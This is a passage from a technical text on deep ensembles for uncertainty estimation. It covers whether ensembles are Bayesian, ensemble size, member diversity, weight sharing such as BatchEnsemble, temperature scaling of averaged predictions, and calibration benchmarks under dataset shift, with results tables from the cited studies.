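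Networks in different basins can make the same predictions. The toy network f(x) = w₁w₂x computes the same function at w₁ = w₂ = 1 and at w₁ = w₂ = −1. Halfway between these settings, both weights are zero and so is the output, so a high-loss barrier separates two settings that compute the same function. Larger networks have many such duplicates, since swapping two hidden units along with their weights does not change the output.

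*Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) compared networks' predictions as well as their weights. Networks trained from different random starts made different predictions. Networks taken from a single training run, or sampled from the region around it, made similar predictions even when their weights were far apart. This explains why an ensemble can help more than a Gaussian around one peak, which may cover a large volume of weights but few different functions.

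### Whether an ensemble is Bayesian

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues called their method non-Bayesian and thought this might be an advantage. As data accumulate, a Bayesian average puts more and more weight on the single best model, whereas an ensemble keeps combining its members, which can work better when none of the available models is right.

Wilson and Izmailov argue that ensembles are approximately Bayesian. Under the usual priors, most of the posterior's probability lies near weights that fit the data well, and each ensemble member is a set of such weights. If only five networks can be used to estimate the model average, networks from different basins will cover more of the plausible functions than near-duplicates from a single basin.

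However, training does not ensure that the share of members in each basin matches that basin's posterior probability. If one basin holds 90% of the posterior probability and another holds 10%, random starts might still reach them equally often. Adding members would then bring the average closer to an equal mixture of the two basins than to the posterior. Gillis and Trappenberg describe one remedy, anchored ensembling, which pulls each member towards its own random draw from the prior so that the ensemble approximates the posterior.

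Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025), in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, make a stronger claim. They proved that a deep ensemble computes an exact Bayesian average, provided the prior may be learned from the training data. (Learning the prior in this way is called empirical Bayes.) The proof uses the ELBO, now with the prior π free to vary along with q:

ELBO(q, π) = E_q[log p(D | w)] − KL(q ‖ π)

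Setting π equal to q makes the penalty zero, leaving only the fit to the data. The fit is highest when q puts all its probability on weights that maximize the likelihood. Any distribution over those weights is optimal, including K equal point masses, one per ensemble member. Applying Bayes' rule to this prior changes nothing, because all the members have the same likelihood. With five members, each has a probability of 1/5 both before and after the update. The ensemble is therefore the exact posterior under this prior, and averaging its members gives the exact model average.

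The theorem assumes that every ensemble member reaches the maximum likelihood exactly, but real training uses weight decay and often stops early. It also assumes that this maximum exists. A classifier that gets every training label right can usually raise its likelihood further by enlarging its logits, so the size of the weights must be limited.

A more serious objection is that the theorem also applies to a single network. A prior that puts all its mass on one maximum-likelihood network is also optimal and equals its own posterior, so a single network would be exactly Bayesian too. The theorem therefore cannot explain why five networks predict better than one. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues acknowledge that it does not identify which optimal prior gives the best uncertainty estimates, and that such priors may be too strong because they make Bayesian inference trivial.

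They see no conflict with a 2024 analysis by Wild and colleagues, who concluded that ensembles are not Bayesian unless the members train jointly with a term that pushes them apart. That analysis fixes the prior in advance, so the disagreement is mostly about whether a prior may depend on the data. If it may not, an ensemble is at best a rough approximation to the posterior. Neither view implies that an ensemble will be well or poorly calibrated.

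### How many members

The benefit of extra members falls off in a predictable way. Suppose the members come from independent runs of the same training procedure, and let V be the variance of one member's predicted probabilities between runs, added up over the classes. The expected Brier score of K members is then

Brier(K) = Brier(∞) + V/K

Two members give half of the possible improvement, five give 80% and ten give 90%. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measured ensembles of up to ten networks on ImageNet. The last column of the table lists the formula's values, with its two constants set from the scores for one and ten members.

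| Members | Error | NLL | Brier | Brier by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2% | 0.959 | 0.317 | 0.317 |
| 2 | 20.5% | 0.867 | 0.294 | 0.294 |
| 3 | 19.7% | 0.836 | 0.286 | 0.286 |
| 5 | 19.1% | 0.809 | 0.280 | 0.280 |
| 10 | 18.7% | 0.789 | 0.275 | 0.275 |

The formula puts the limit for an infinitely large ensemble at about 0.270. Going from five members to ten doubles the training time and gains about 0.005. This supports the common choice of five for predictions on familiar data. (The later section on shifted data covers how much size matters there.)

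Five members are harder to justify if a system acts on the disagreement between them. A standard deviation estimated from five members has a relative error of about 35%, which makes it even less reliable than one from ten dropout passes. A threshold on disagreement would then flag some inputs mostly by chance.

ECE is a poor guide for choosing the number of ensemble members. In one of Jordahn and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-100, going from 5 members to 20 improved the NLL from 0.719 to 0.672 but raised the ECE from 0.019 to 0.028. Averaging the members' predictions lowers confidence, which can leave a large ensemble under-confident. Temperature scaling can correct much of this.

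### What should make the members differ

Older ensemble methods gave each member different data. In bagging, each member trains on N examples drawn with replacement from the N available, so it sees on average a fraction 1 − (1 − 1/N)^N of the distinct examples, or about 63% for large N. This suits decision trees, which would otherwise come out nearly identical. Neural networks already differ because of their random initialization, and they lose accuracy with less data. Bagging made the results worse in Lakshminarayanan and colleagues' experiments.

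#### Cross-validation ensembles

A milder version of resampling is common in medical imaging. In five-fold cross-validation, researchers divide the data into five parts and train five networks, each with a different part left out. They do this to estimate accuracy, but they can also use the five networks as an ensemble without further training. nnU-Net, a widely used program for outlining organs and tumours in scans, averages the networks' predictions by default.

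Kirscher, Bujotzek and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Folds*, checked 14 studies that used ensembles for uncertainty in this field. Of the ten that reported using deep ensembles, seven had used cross-validation ensembles instead. Two members of a cross-validation ensemble may disagree about a rare condition simply because one member's training data contained no examples of it.

Kirscher and colleagues then trained five-member ensembles of both kinds with the same network and settings. The table reports a calibration error similar to ECE and the area under the risk-coverage curve. Lower is better for both scores.

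| Images | Calibration error, cross-validation | Calibration error, deep ensemble | Risk-coverage area, cross-validation | Risk-coverage area, deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pelvic MRI | 0.193 | 0.167 | 0.097 | 0.093 |
| Abdominal CT | 0.196 | 0.183 | 0.046 | 0.044 |
| Retinal photographs | 0.199 | 0.179 | 0.057 | 0.055 |

The deep ensemble and the cross-validation ensemble outlined the organs about equally well, but the deep ensemble was significantly better calibrated on all three datasets. Kirscher and colleagues also recommend it for detecting failures, but the evidence for that is weaker, since none of the differences in risk-coverage area was statistically significant. On the CT scans and retinal photographs, the cross-validation ensemble's uncertainty slightly better matched the places where human experts disagreed.

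Each member of the deep ensemble had 25% more training data than each member of the cross-validation ensemble, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of different data from the effect of less data. A practitioner who uses cross-validation gets both effects anyway. Four of the five cross-validation members have trained on any given case, so fitting a temperature to their averaged prediction also requires setting aside extra data that no member has seen.

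#### Forcing members to disagree

The squared error of an ensemble, like that of a dropout average, equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their predictions. NLL splits in a similar way, with a diversity term that grows as the members' predictions differ more. Adding a term to the training loss that rewards diversity may still make the ensemble worse, because the members' average loss can increase by more than the diversity term does.

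In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (2023), Abe, Buchanan and colleagues trained 574 ensembles using four such terms. Most of the ensembles had four members. Rewarding diversity improved 73% of the ensembles of small networks, but it made 61% of the ensembles of large networks worse and had no significant effect on another 29%. On ImageNet, an ordinary ensemble of three ResNet-18 networks reached 71.5% accuracy, which fell to 71.1% with a moderate reward for diversity and to 70.2% with a strong one. NLL, Brier score and ECE showed a similar pattern on the smaller datasets, as did accuracy on a newly collected test set.

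Their explanation is that most predictions of a large classifier are already confident and right. Suppose two members both give the true class a probability of 0.99, so the ensemble's NLL is 0.01. To make them disagree, at least one must give a lower probability, because there is almost no room above 0.99. If one falls to 0.80, the average is 0.895 and the NLL rises to 0.11. When both members are unsure, one probability can rise while the other falls, without necessarily lowering the average. Small networks make more unsure predictions, so disagreement can help them more.

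A diversity term would do no harm if it affected only predictions that would otherwise be wrong, but training cannot identify these in advance. Abe and colleagues found that most of the test images on which the term increased disagreement would have been classified correctly by an ordinary ensemble. The problem is largely specific to classification. In regression, an overestimate by one member can cancel an underestimate by another, and large regression networks could benefit from the extra diversity.

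Penalizing diversity instead of encouraging it left 74% of the large-network ensembles tested as good as before or better. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a deep ensemble works well simply because its members disagree a lot.

#### Different designs and training settings

Members can also differ in architecture or in training settings such as the learning rate, which does not require making any member worse. Abe and colleagues assembled over 1,000 ensembles of four networks from a pool of 304 trained networks. Some ensembles mixed designs, and others used four networks of the same design. Mixed ensembles were slightly better for the same average member quality. But member quality mattered much more, and the best ensembles consisted of strong networks that made very similar predictions.

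If several good networks of different designs are already available, combining them improves results with little extra effort. A clearly weaker network is not worth including just for variety. Someone training from scratch will usually do better by choosing the strongest network they have the resources to train K times and changing only the random initialization.

### Sharing weights between members

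Five members need five times the training, memory and prediction time of one. BatchEnsemble, which Wen, Tran and Ba introduced in 2020, cuts the memory by giving all the members a common weight matrix W in each layer. Member k has only two vectors of its own, r_k and s_k, and uses the weights

W_k = W ∘ (r_k s_kᵀ)

where ∘ multiplies entry by entry. Each member thus rescales the rows and columns of the same matrix. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, five separate members need 5 million weights, while BatchEnsemble needs 1.01 million. All the members can also run together in one batch.

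Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) tested it with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, averaging over five seeds. In the table, disagreement is the epistemic term of the entropy decomposition, measured on CIFAR-10 test images. The AUROC is for distinguishing photographs of house numbers from CIFAR-10 images.

| Method | Accuracy | NLL | ECE | Disagreement | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
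| Single network | 94.1% | 0.237 | 0.034 | – | 0.893 |
| MC dropout | 93.6% | 0.210 | 0.021 | 0.022 | 0.884 |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8% | 0.230 | 0.032 | 0.002 | 0.888 |
| Deep ensemble | 95.2% | 0.152 | 0.007 | 0.037 | 0.924 |

BatchEnsemble performed almost exactly like a single network. Even on severely corrupted images, the disagreement between its members was only 0.008, compared with 0.176 for the deep ensemble. In a smaller test on handwritten digits, the four members of a BatchEnsemble had nearly identical weights and almost always predicted the same class.

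Zamyatin and colleagues also point out that BatchEnsemble can reach only a vanishingly small part of the weight space available to separate networks. This is weak evidence, because it is true of any method that stores fewer numbers than K full networks. The measured disagreement is much stronger evidence. Their experiments also have limits. Wen and colleagues had reported better results with larger networks and three to five times as many passes through the training data, and Zamyatin and colleagues attribute most of the difference to scale.

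Blørstad and colleagues reached a much more favourable conclusion about BatchEnsemble, using ten-member ensembles on tabular and time-series data. On Adult, a census dataset for predicting income, BatchEnsemble had the best accuracy, NLL and Brier score, and it tied with the deep ensemble on ECE. It used 7,584 parameters, compared with 46,100 for the deep ensemble. It also had the best NLL on both forecasting tasks, electricity production and daily temperature. On some smaller datasets, all the methods performed about the same.

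Its members did disagree when the data shifted. Its epistemic variance rose from 0.001 on the original California data to 0.073 on the shifted version. The deep ensemble's rose from 0.001 to 0.386, even though the two methods made errors of similar size. A disagreement threshold that works for one would therefore not work for the other.

Blørstad and colleagues suspect that convolutional layers, which reuse the same weights across an image, make it hard for BatchEnsemble members to become different. They admit that this does not explain the result on handwritten digits, where the network had no convolutions. Layer width may be part of the explanation. Their networks had hidden layers of only 32 units, so a member's own vectors amounted to about 6% of the 1,024 weights between two such layers. With 1,000 units, they would amount to 0.2%. No experiment has yet tested this directly, so anyone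 using BatchEnsemble should measure how often its members disagree on held-out data, which takes only a few minutes.

Masksembles and MIMO (multi-input multi-output) share weights in other ways. Masksembles resembles dropout with a small set of on-off masks that are fixed before training, each defining one member. The designer can choose how much the masks overlap. With little overlap, the members share few weights and behave more like separate networks, but each has less capacity. MIMO trains one network to take several unrelated examples at once and predict a label for each. At prediction time, the user fills all the input slots with copies of the same example and averages the outputs, which needs only one pass. The network needs enough spare capacity to hold several nearly independent predictors.

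### Giving each member its own distribution

Fitting SWAG or a Laplace approximation around each member adds the width that a deep ensemble ignores. The result is a mixture:

q(w) = (1/K) · [ q₁(w) + … + q_K(w) ]

where q_k is a distribution around member k. Wilson and Izmailov called the version with SWAG Gaussians MultiSWAG. Since it represents more of the posterior than either method alone, one would expect it to predict better.

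Jordahn and colleagues tested this on four datasets: CIFAR-10 (with two sizes of network), CIFAR-100, sentences from film reviews, and the energies of small molecules. They trained each model 30 times from different random starts, then drew 30 random combinations of these networks for each ensemble size of 2, 5, 10 and 20 members. They fitted SWAG, a last-layer Laplace approximation, or a last-layer Laplace approximation reshaped by a normalizing flow (a learned transformation that can make a Gaussian non-Gaussian) around each member. Any two of the 20-member ensembles share about 13 networks on average, so the spread between them understates how much freshly trained ensembles would vary.

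Local distributions helped small ensembles and usually hurt large ones on familiar data. The researchers ranked five methods by NLL, with 1 as the best. The plain ensemble's average rank improved from 4.6 with one member to 2.2 with 20, while SWAG's worsened from 1.4 to 3.1. The following results are for CIFAR-100, from a version of the experiment with batch normalization.

| Members | NLL, plain | NLL, with last-layer Laplace | ECE, plain | ECE, with last-layer Laplace |
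|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.949 | 0.885 | 0.082 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 0.719 | 0.736 | 0.019 | 0.070 |
| 10 | 0.688 | 0.717 | 0.025 | 0.078 |
| 20 | 0.672 | 0.708 | 0.028 | 0.084 |

Accuracy was nearly the same with and without the Laplace approximation at every size, so the difference is in confidence. A likely reason is that the researchers tuned each local distribution to calibrate its own member, and averaging calibrated members can produce an under-confident ensemble. If so, fitting a temperature to the averaged predictions might remove much of the gap, but the published comparison does not include this step.

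Jordahn and colleagues ruled out two simpler explanations. Sampling error was not the cause, because results stopped improving by 200 sampled weight settings. Weighting the ensemble members equally was not the cause either, because the best weighting found on validation data was almost exactly equal.

In their most informative test, they shrank the local distributions by multiplying every covariance matrix by a factor λ between 1 and 0.001. A value near zero turns the mixture back into an ensemble of points. Some shrinking improved the NLL in nearly every case on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For SWAG on CIFAR-10, an intermediate λ beat both the full-width mixture and the plain ensemble, most clearly with 5 or 10 members. The local distributions therefore contained something useful but were too wide for use in an ensemble.

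Some of SWAG's apparent benefit also came from averaging weights, which gave its approximate posterior a better centre. An ensemble using only the averaged weights, with no spread around them, often did better than the full SWAG mixture. On the molecule data, the SWAG mixture slightly beat the plain ensemble, but the ensemble of averaged weights did better still. Ensembles of MC dropout networks kept an advantage over plain ensembles on the molecule and film review data, even with 20 members. Jordahn and colleagues suggest that dropout's regularization during training may explain this advantage.

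The mixtures detected unfamiliar inputs better at every ensemble size. With 10 or more members, though, the gain in AUROC was very small and usually came with a worse NLL on familiar data, and the best local distribution varied by dataset.

SWAG mixtures are hard to justify because they need so much memory. With the 100 stored deviations that most of these experiments used, a five-member mixture takes about as much memory as 510 networks, roughly 25 times as much as a plain ensemble of 20. Prediction also took 200 forward passes in these tests. A last-layer Laplace approximation adds very little memory, so it is worth trying when there is room for only one or two networks. When there is room for five or more, it is usually better to use the memory for another plain member.

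## Averaging members and correcting the average with a temperature

Averaging the predictions of several networks usually makes them more accurate but less confident. This improves calibration if the members are over-confident, but if they are already calibrated, their average tends to be under-confident, as probably happened with the individually tuned members in the experiments of Jordahn and colleagues. A single temperature can correct most of this error, but it has to be chosen for the average rather than for each member.

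### Why averaging lowers confidence

Let pₖ be the class probabilities from member k, p̄ their average, and c the class that the average favours. No member can give c a higher probability than it gives its own favourite class, so

p̄(c) = (1/K) Σₖ pₖ(c) ≤ (1/K) Σₖ max pₖ

The average prediction is therefore never more confident than its members are on average. It is less confident only on inputs where the members favour different classes.

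Entropy rises whenever the members' probabilities differ at all, even if they favour the same class. Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, write the increase as an average of KL divergences:

H(p̄) − (1/K) Σₖ H(pₖ) = (1/K) Σₖ KL(pₖ ‖ p̄) ≥ 0

The left-hand side is the disagreement term from the entropy decomposition. It can't be negative because KL divergences are never negative, so the entropy of the averaged prediction is at least the average entropy of the members' predictions.

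Wu and Gales (2021), in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, applied the bound on confidence to an ensemble in which each member's average confidence equals its accuracy. The ensemble's average confidence then can't exceed the members' average accuracy. If the ensemble is more accurate than its members, which is the usual reason for building one, it must be under-confident.

They also proved that averaging preserves one kind of calibration. If each member's probabilities for a class add up to the number of cases of that class, then so do the ensemble's. A hospital could use such an ensemble to predict how many scans in a batch show a tumour, even though the ensemble's confidence in its answers is lower than its accuracy.

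### A worked example with two clues

Suppose two members answer a yes-or-no question whose correct answer is "yes" half the time. Each sees a different clue, and the clues are independent given the correct answer. Each member is right 80% of the time and gives its answer a probability of 0.8, so both are perfectly calibrated.

The two members are both right in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases and both wrong in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they agree in 68%. When they agree, the average is still 0.8, but the shared answer is right with probability 0.64/0.68 = 0.94. When they disagree, the average is 0.5, which is the correct probability for each answer.

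| | Share of cases | Average | True probability | Average after T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members agree | 68% | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Members disagree | 32% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

ECE = 0.68 × |0.941 − 0.800| + 0.32 × 0 ≈ 0.10

The error arises because two independent clues that agree are stronger evidence than one, but the average of 0.8 and 0.8 is only 0.8. By Bayes' rule, each clue multiplies the odds by 4, so two give odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.94. With two classes, the logit is the logarithm of the odds, so the average has a logit of log 4 and the right answer has a logit of log 16, which is twice as large. Dividing the average's logit by a temperature of 0.5 doubles it and removes the error. When the clues disagree, the logit is zero, so the temperature has no effect.

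Averaging still improves the prediction in this example, even though it worsens calibration. The NLL is 0.500 for one member, 0.429 for the average and 0.374 for the average after temperature scaling.

The right temperature depends on the members. If each member assigned its prediction a probability of 0.94 but was right 80% of the time, their average would be calibrated without correction. If both received the same clue, they would always agree and be right 80% of the time, so the average of 0.8 would be calibrated and a temperature of 0.5 would make it over-confident. Members of a real ensemble learn from the same data, so their errors partly overlap, and the temperature has to be chosen using held-out examples.

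### Tests on trained networks

Rahaman and Thiery (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, saw the same pattern in ResNets trained on all of CIFAR-100.

| Prediction | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 70.8% | 9.8% | 1.17 | 0.411 |
| Average of such networks | 78.4% | 5.9% | 0.782 | 0.308 |
| Single network with its own temperature | 70.8% | 2.1% | 1.07 | 0.396 |
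| Average of networks with their own temperatures | 78.4% | 13.2% | 0.859 | 0.331 |
| Average, then one temperature | 78.4% | 3.4% | 0.770 | 0.303 |

Calibrating each network before averaging more than doubled the ensemble's ECE, from 5.9% to 13.2%. Averaging raised accuracy by 7.6 points but could not raise confidence, so an ensemble of nearly calibrated networks was bound to have accuracy well above its confidence. The average of uncalibrated networks was probably under-confident too, since the best temperature for an ensemble was below 1 in all of Rahaman and Thiery's experiments.

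The effect also occurs outside deep ensembles. In networks trained with mixup, an augmentation method described below, averaging raised the ECE on CIFAR-100 from 3.3% to 5.5% for SWAG and from 4.9% to 9.1% for MC dropout.

Wu and Gales trained ensembles of ten networks on 45,000 CIFAR-100 images and fitted temperatures on another 5,000. The table gives the ECE on the test set. In the "before averaging" column, each member has its own temperature, fitted to calibrate the ensemble rather than the individual members.

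| Network | Single network | Plain average | Temperatures before averaging | One temperature after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 2.9% | 11.6% | 3.2% | 2.2% |
| DenseNet-100 | 11.7% | 2.5% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | 9.4% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Wide ResNet | 4.8% | 3.2% | 1.9% | 1.8% |

Averaging made calibration much worse for the nearly calibrated LeNet and much better for the over-confident DenseNets. Mixing designs can also hurt calibration. When Wu and Gales gave a LeNet ensemble the same weight as ensembles of the three stronger designs, the combined ECE was 15.5%, and applying a single temperature reduced it to 2.0%.

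They chose temperatures by ECE, which sometimes worsened other metrics. For DenseNet-100, scaling after averaging lowered the ECE but raised the NLL from 0.670 to 0.685. Rahaman and Thiery minimized the NLL instead, which is safer because the NLL is a proper score.

Fredsgaard and Schmidt recently confirmed the main result but found smaller benefits. They compared individual temperatures with a shared one on images, molecular graphs, tabular data and news articles, using ensembles of four or eight networks. On CIFAR-10, giving each network its own temperature improved the networks' calibration but worsened the ensemble's. A shared temperature fitted to the ensemble was preferable overall, but the gains were often modest, and on the molecular graphs it could make the ECE worse.

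They also found a way to make the correction largely unnecessary. Normally each member stops training when its own held-out NLL stops improving. They instead trained all the members until the ensemble's held-out NLL stopped improving. The members trained for longer and usually became more over-confident, but the ensemble improved, and temperature scaling then added no significant benefit. This fits the two-clue example, where over-confident members had a calibrated average.

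Whether averaging will help a new model therefore depends on how confident its members are. Ordinary training still often produces over-confident ones. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports an ECE of 9.2% for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and 17.2% for the language model Llama 3 8B after fine-tuning on difficult science questions. The paper's training method cut these to 1.3% and 3.6%. It did not test ensembles, but Wu and Gales's argument implies that averaging such well-calibrated networks would make the ensemble under-confident if it improved accuracy. Averaging could also worsen the calibration of recent image models such as ConvNeXt, which are already under-confident on familiar data.

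### The order of averaging and scaling

There are three common ways to combine averaging with temperature scaling.

- **Calibrate each member, then average.** Each member gets the temperature that minimizes its own NLL. The average is then usually under-confident.
- **Fit a shared temperature jointly.** The prediction is (1/K) Σₖ softmax(zₖ / T), where zₖ are the logits of member k, and T minimizes the NLL of this average.
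- **Average, then calibrate.** The prediction is softmax(log p̄ / T), and T again minimizes the NLL of the result.

In the two-clue example, the joint fit also gives T = 0.5. This temperature raises each member's probability from 0.8 to 0.94, which is too high for that member but makes the average correct. Rahaman and Thiery likewise observed that the joint fit left the individual networks in trained ensembles slightly over-confident and their average nearly calibrated.

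To compare the three orders, they trained ensembles of 30 networks with mixup on small datasets, such as 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, and repeated each fit with 50 different held-out sets. Calibrating each member first did worse than scaling jointly or scaling after averaging, which performed about equally well. Replacing the average with a median, or dropping outlying predictions before averaging, did not consistently help. Fredsgaard and Schmidt also found almost no difference between scaling jointly and scaling after averaging, though they used only one random seed for this comparison.

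Averaging the members before applying the temperature is the simpler choice. It never changes the predicted class, whereas scaling before averaging occasionally does. It also leaves the members' probabilities unchanged, so refitting the temperature doesn't affect what a threshold on their disagreement means.

### Averaging probabilities or logits

Averaging logits instead of probabilities gives

softmax( (1/K) Σₖ zₖ )

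which is the geometric mean of the members' probabilities, rescaled to add up to one. With a shared temperature, the order of scaling and averaging then makes no difference, because dividing every logit by T also divides their average by T.

Averaging logits works particularly well when members have independent clues. If a third member with its own clue joins the example, the shared answer is right with probability 0.985 when all three agree, and the majority is right with probability 0.80 when they split two to one. Averaging logits and dividing by T = 1/3 gives exactly these values. Averaging probabilities gives 0.80 and 0.60, and no single temperature corrects both exactly. The temperature with the lowest NLL, about 0.31, changes these to 0.988 and 0.786, leaving an ECE of only about 0.01.

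When logits are averaged, one extreme member can overrule the others. Suppose three members give a class probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.0001. The average probability is 0.60, but averaging the logits gives only 0.17. An ensemble is supposed to limit the damage from one confidently wrong member, which is a good reason to average probabilities. The Bayesian argument also supports averaging probabilities. However, none of the experiments above compared the two methods, and in the three-clue example a fitted temperature nearly removes the difference between them.

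### Mixup and label smoothing

Some training methods lower confidence by softening the labels. Mixup blends two training images and their labels in the same proportion, so a blended image might be labeled 70% cat and 30% dog. Label smoothing moves a small share of the probability from the true class to the other classes. Both can help a single over-confident network. In Xie and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100, label smoothing cut the ECE of a ResNet-50 from 9.2% to 4.0%, and mixup cut it to 5.4%.

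Either method lowers confidence, and combining it with an ensemble lowers confidence again. In *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration* (2020), Wen, Jerfel and colleagues trained deep ensembles of four Wide ResNets with and without mixup.

| Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.7% | 0.8% | 82.7% | 2.1% |
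| Mixup | 97.1% | 6.2% | 83.9% | 9.4% |
| Mixup on over-confident classes only | 97.0% | 1.9% | 83.7% | 5.2% |

Mixup made the ensembles more accurate but left their confidence far too low. Label smoothing also harmed the calibration of ensembles on CIFAR-10, especially when it moved 20% or more of the probability away from the true class.

The last row shows the results of Wen and colleagues' remedy. After each pass through the training data, they compare confidence with accuracy for each class on held-out images, then apply mixup only to the classes where confidence is too high. This gave BatchEnsemble a lower ECE than ordinary training on both datasets, but removed only part of the damage to calibration in deep ensembles.

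They suggest that augmentations that don't change the labels, such as AugMix, combine better with ensembles. Their results only partly support this, since AugMix lowered the deep ensemble's ECE to 0.6% on CIFAR-10 but raised it to 5.1% on CIFAR-100. In *Diverse Ensembles Improve Calibration* (2020), Stickland and Murray give each member a different augmentation and mix in some unaltered images to protect calibration on familiar data.

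With held-out labels, there is no need to give up mixup. Rahaman and Thiery averaged 30 networks trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and then fitted a temperature, and the result was clearly better with mixup than without it. Without held-out labels, ordinary training is the safer choice for an ensemble that will see familiar data. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, where networks tend to be over-confident, Wen and colleagues' mixup ensemble had the lower ECE, 8.0% compared with 9.8%. (The next section explains why a temperature fitted on familiar data may not suit shifted data.)

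### How much held-out data a temperature needs

A temperature is a single number, so a few hundred examples can be enough to fit it. In the two-clue example, a sampling error of one standard deviation in either direction moves the corrected probability from 0.94 to about 0.89 or 0.97 with 50 examples, and to 0.93 or 0.95 with 500.

Very small held-out sets carry a worse risk. With 50 examples, there is a 13% chance that the members never all misclassify the same example. The NLL then keeps falling as T approaches zero, so the fit pushes confidence towards 100%. The number of errors in the held-out set therefore matters as much as its size, and an accurate model needs more examples because it makes fewer errors.

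Fredsgaard and Schmidt may have run into this problem. With 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training data (50 images) held out, one of their setups with individual temperatures averaged 13.7% error, compared with 4.1% without scaling. One complete failure in the ten runs would produce that average. Holding out too much also hurts, because the members lose training data. The ensemble's error was 4.1% with 1% of the data held out, 4.3% with 5% and 4.7% with 20%. Holding out 1–5% usually worked best across their four tasks.

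All the members should hold out the same examples, unlike in cross-validation ensembles. If data are too scarce for that, Fredsgaard and Schmidt suggest overlapping held-out sets, in which each member shares half of its set with one neighbour and half with another. Each pair of neighbours can then be scored on data that neither has seen. However, a temperature that suits pairs may be too high for the whole ensemble. If the members used independent clues, averaging their logits would require a temperature of 1/2 for two members but 1/8 for eight. Real members' clues overlap much more, so the difference should be smaller.

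## Testing calibration on shifted data

Fitting a temperature closes the average gap between confidence and accuracy on images like those used for the fit. If next month's images are blurrier, accuracy will fall, and confidence may not fall with it. Shift tests measure the gap between the two on shifted data.

### Corrupted images, new domains and unknown classes

Most image studies use damaged copies of a standard test set, usually CIFAR-10-C or ImageNet-C. Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich built both by adding noise, blur, fog, compression artefacts and similar damage at five strengths. With 16 kinds of damage, each test image has 80 altered copies.

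In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) warn that findings on artificial corruptions may not carry over to real shifts. They used eight tasks with natural changes of domain, such as mammograms from a different scanner, tissue slides from a different staining protocol and wildlife photographs from new locations. In several of these tasks, class frequencies also changed, which can harm calibration even if every image resembles the training data.

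For inputs of unknown classes, where no answer is right, studies report entropy, confidence or AUROC instead of accuracy and calibration.

### The 2019 benchmark

In the influential *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) compared seven ways of producing probabilities: a single network, the same network with a fitted temperature, MC dropout, dropout before the last layer only, mean-field variational inference, variational inference on the last layer only, and a deep ensemble of ten networks. They tuned each method's settings on unshifted validation data, except on ImageNet, and then applied the trained models to shifted data.

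The table gives the results over all 80 combinations of corruption and strength. The upper quartile is the ECE that a quarter of the combinations exceeded. The networks were a 20-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one for ImageNet.

| Method | CIFAR-10 ECE, median | CIFAR-10 ECE, upper quartile | CIFAR-10 Brier, median | ImageNet ECE, median | ImageNet ECE, upper quartile | ImageNet Brier, median |
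|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.425 | 0.102 | 0.164 | 0.733 |
| With fitted temperature | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.392 | 0.072 | 0.129 | 0.726 |
| MC dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.349 | 0.043 | 0.109 | 0.754 |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.416 | 0.071 | 0.123 | 0.723 |
| Variational inference | 0.064 | 0.187 | 0.363 | – | – | – |
| Last-layer variational inference | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.431 | 0.106 | 0.148 | 0.766 |
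| Deep ensemble of 10 | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.299 | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.667 |

Accuracy and calibration got worse with shift for every method, and methods that were well calibrated on unshifted data usually did not stay so on shifted data. Temperature scaling gave a low ECE under mild corruption, but its ECE rose steeply as the corruption grew. On CIFAR-10, MC dropout's median result was about the same as the ensemble's, and the ensemble did better only on the harder corruptions. Five members were enough for most of the ensemble's advantage, although results kept improving slightly up to 50.

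Last-layer dropout had a higher ECE than full dropout on both datasets, and on CIFAR-10 it was no better calibrated than the single network. A likely reason is that last-layer methods cannot represent uncertainty about the features. Ovadia and colleagues conclude that full dropout is better than both last-layer dropout and temperature scaling, but their ImageNet results support this only for ECE. Full dropout had a worse Brier score on ImageNet than last-layer dropout, temperature scaling and even the uncorrected network.

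The benchmark also included text and advertising data. The team trained a text classifier on ten internet newsgroups and tested it on posts from ten others. Only the ensemble was consistently less certain about the unfamiliar posts. The team also tested a model that predicts clicks on advertisements, replacing categorical features with random values. Temperature scaling worsened calibration, raising the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113, and the ensemble, at 0.100, was no better calibrated than a single network. Dropout had the lowest ECE, 0.085, and its Brier score was better than the ensemble's once more than 60% of the features were random.

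A test on bacterial DNA used a mix of sequences from ten known classes and 60 unknown ones. The ensemble did best, but fewer than 65% of its predictions with a confidence of 0.9 or more were right.

On handwritten digits, a different method did best. Variational inference had the lowest accuracy on ordinary digits but by far the best Brier score when the digits were strongly rotated or moved sideways. It was the least confident method overall, and its confident answers were more often right. On CIFAR-10, which is harder, its Brier score was worse than those of dropout and the ensemble, even after changes to the network and careful tuning. It was also difficult to get working on ImageNet and the text model. Success on digits alone is therefore weak evidence that a new approximate posterior will work well on harder data.

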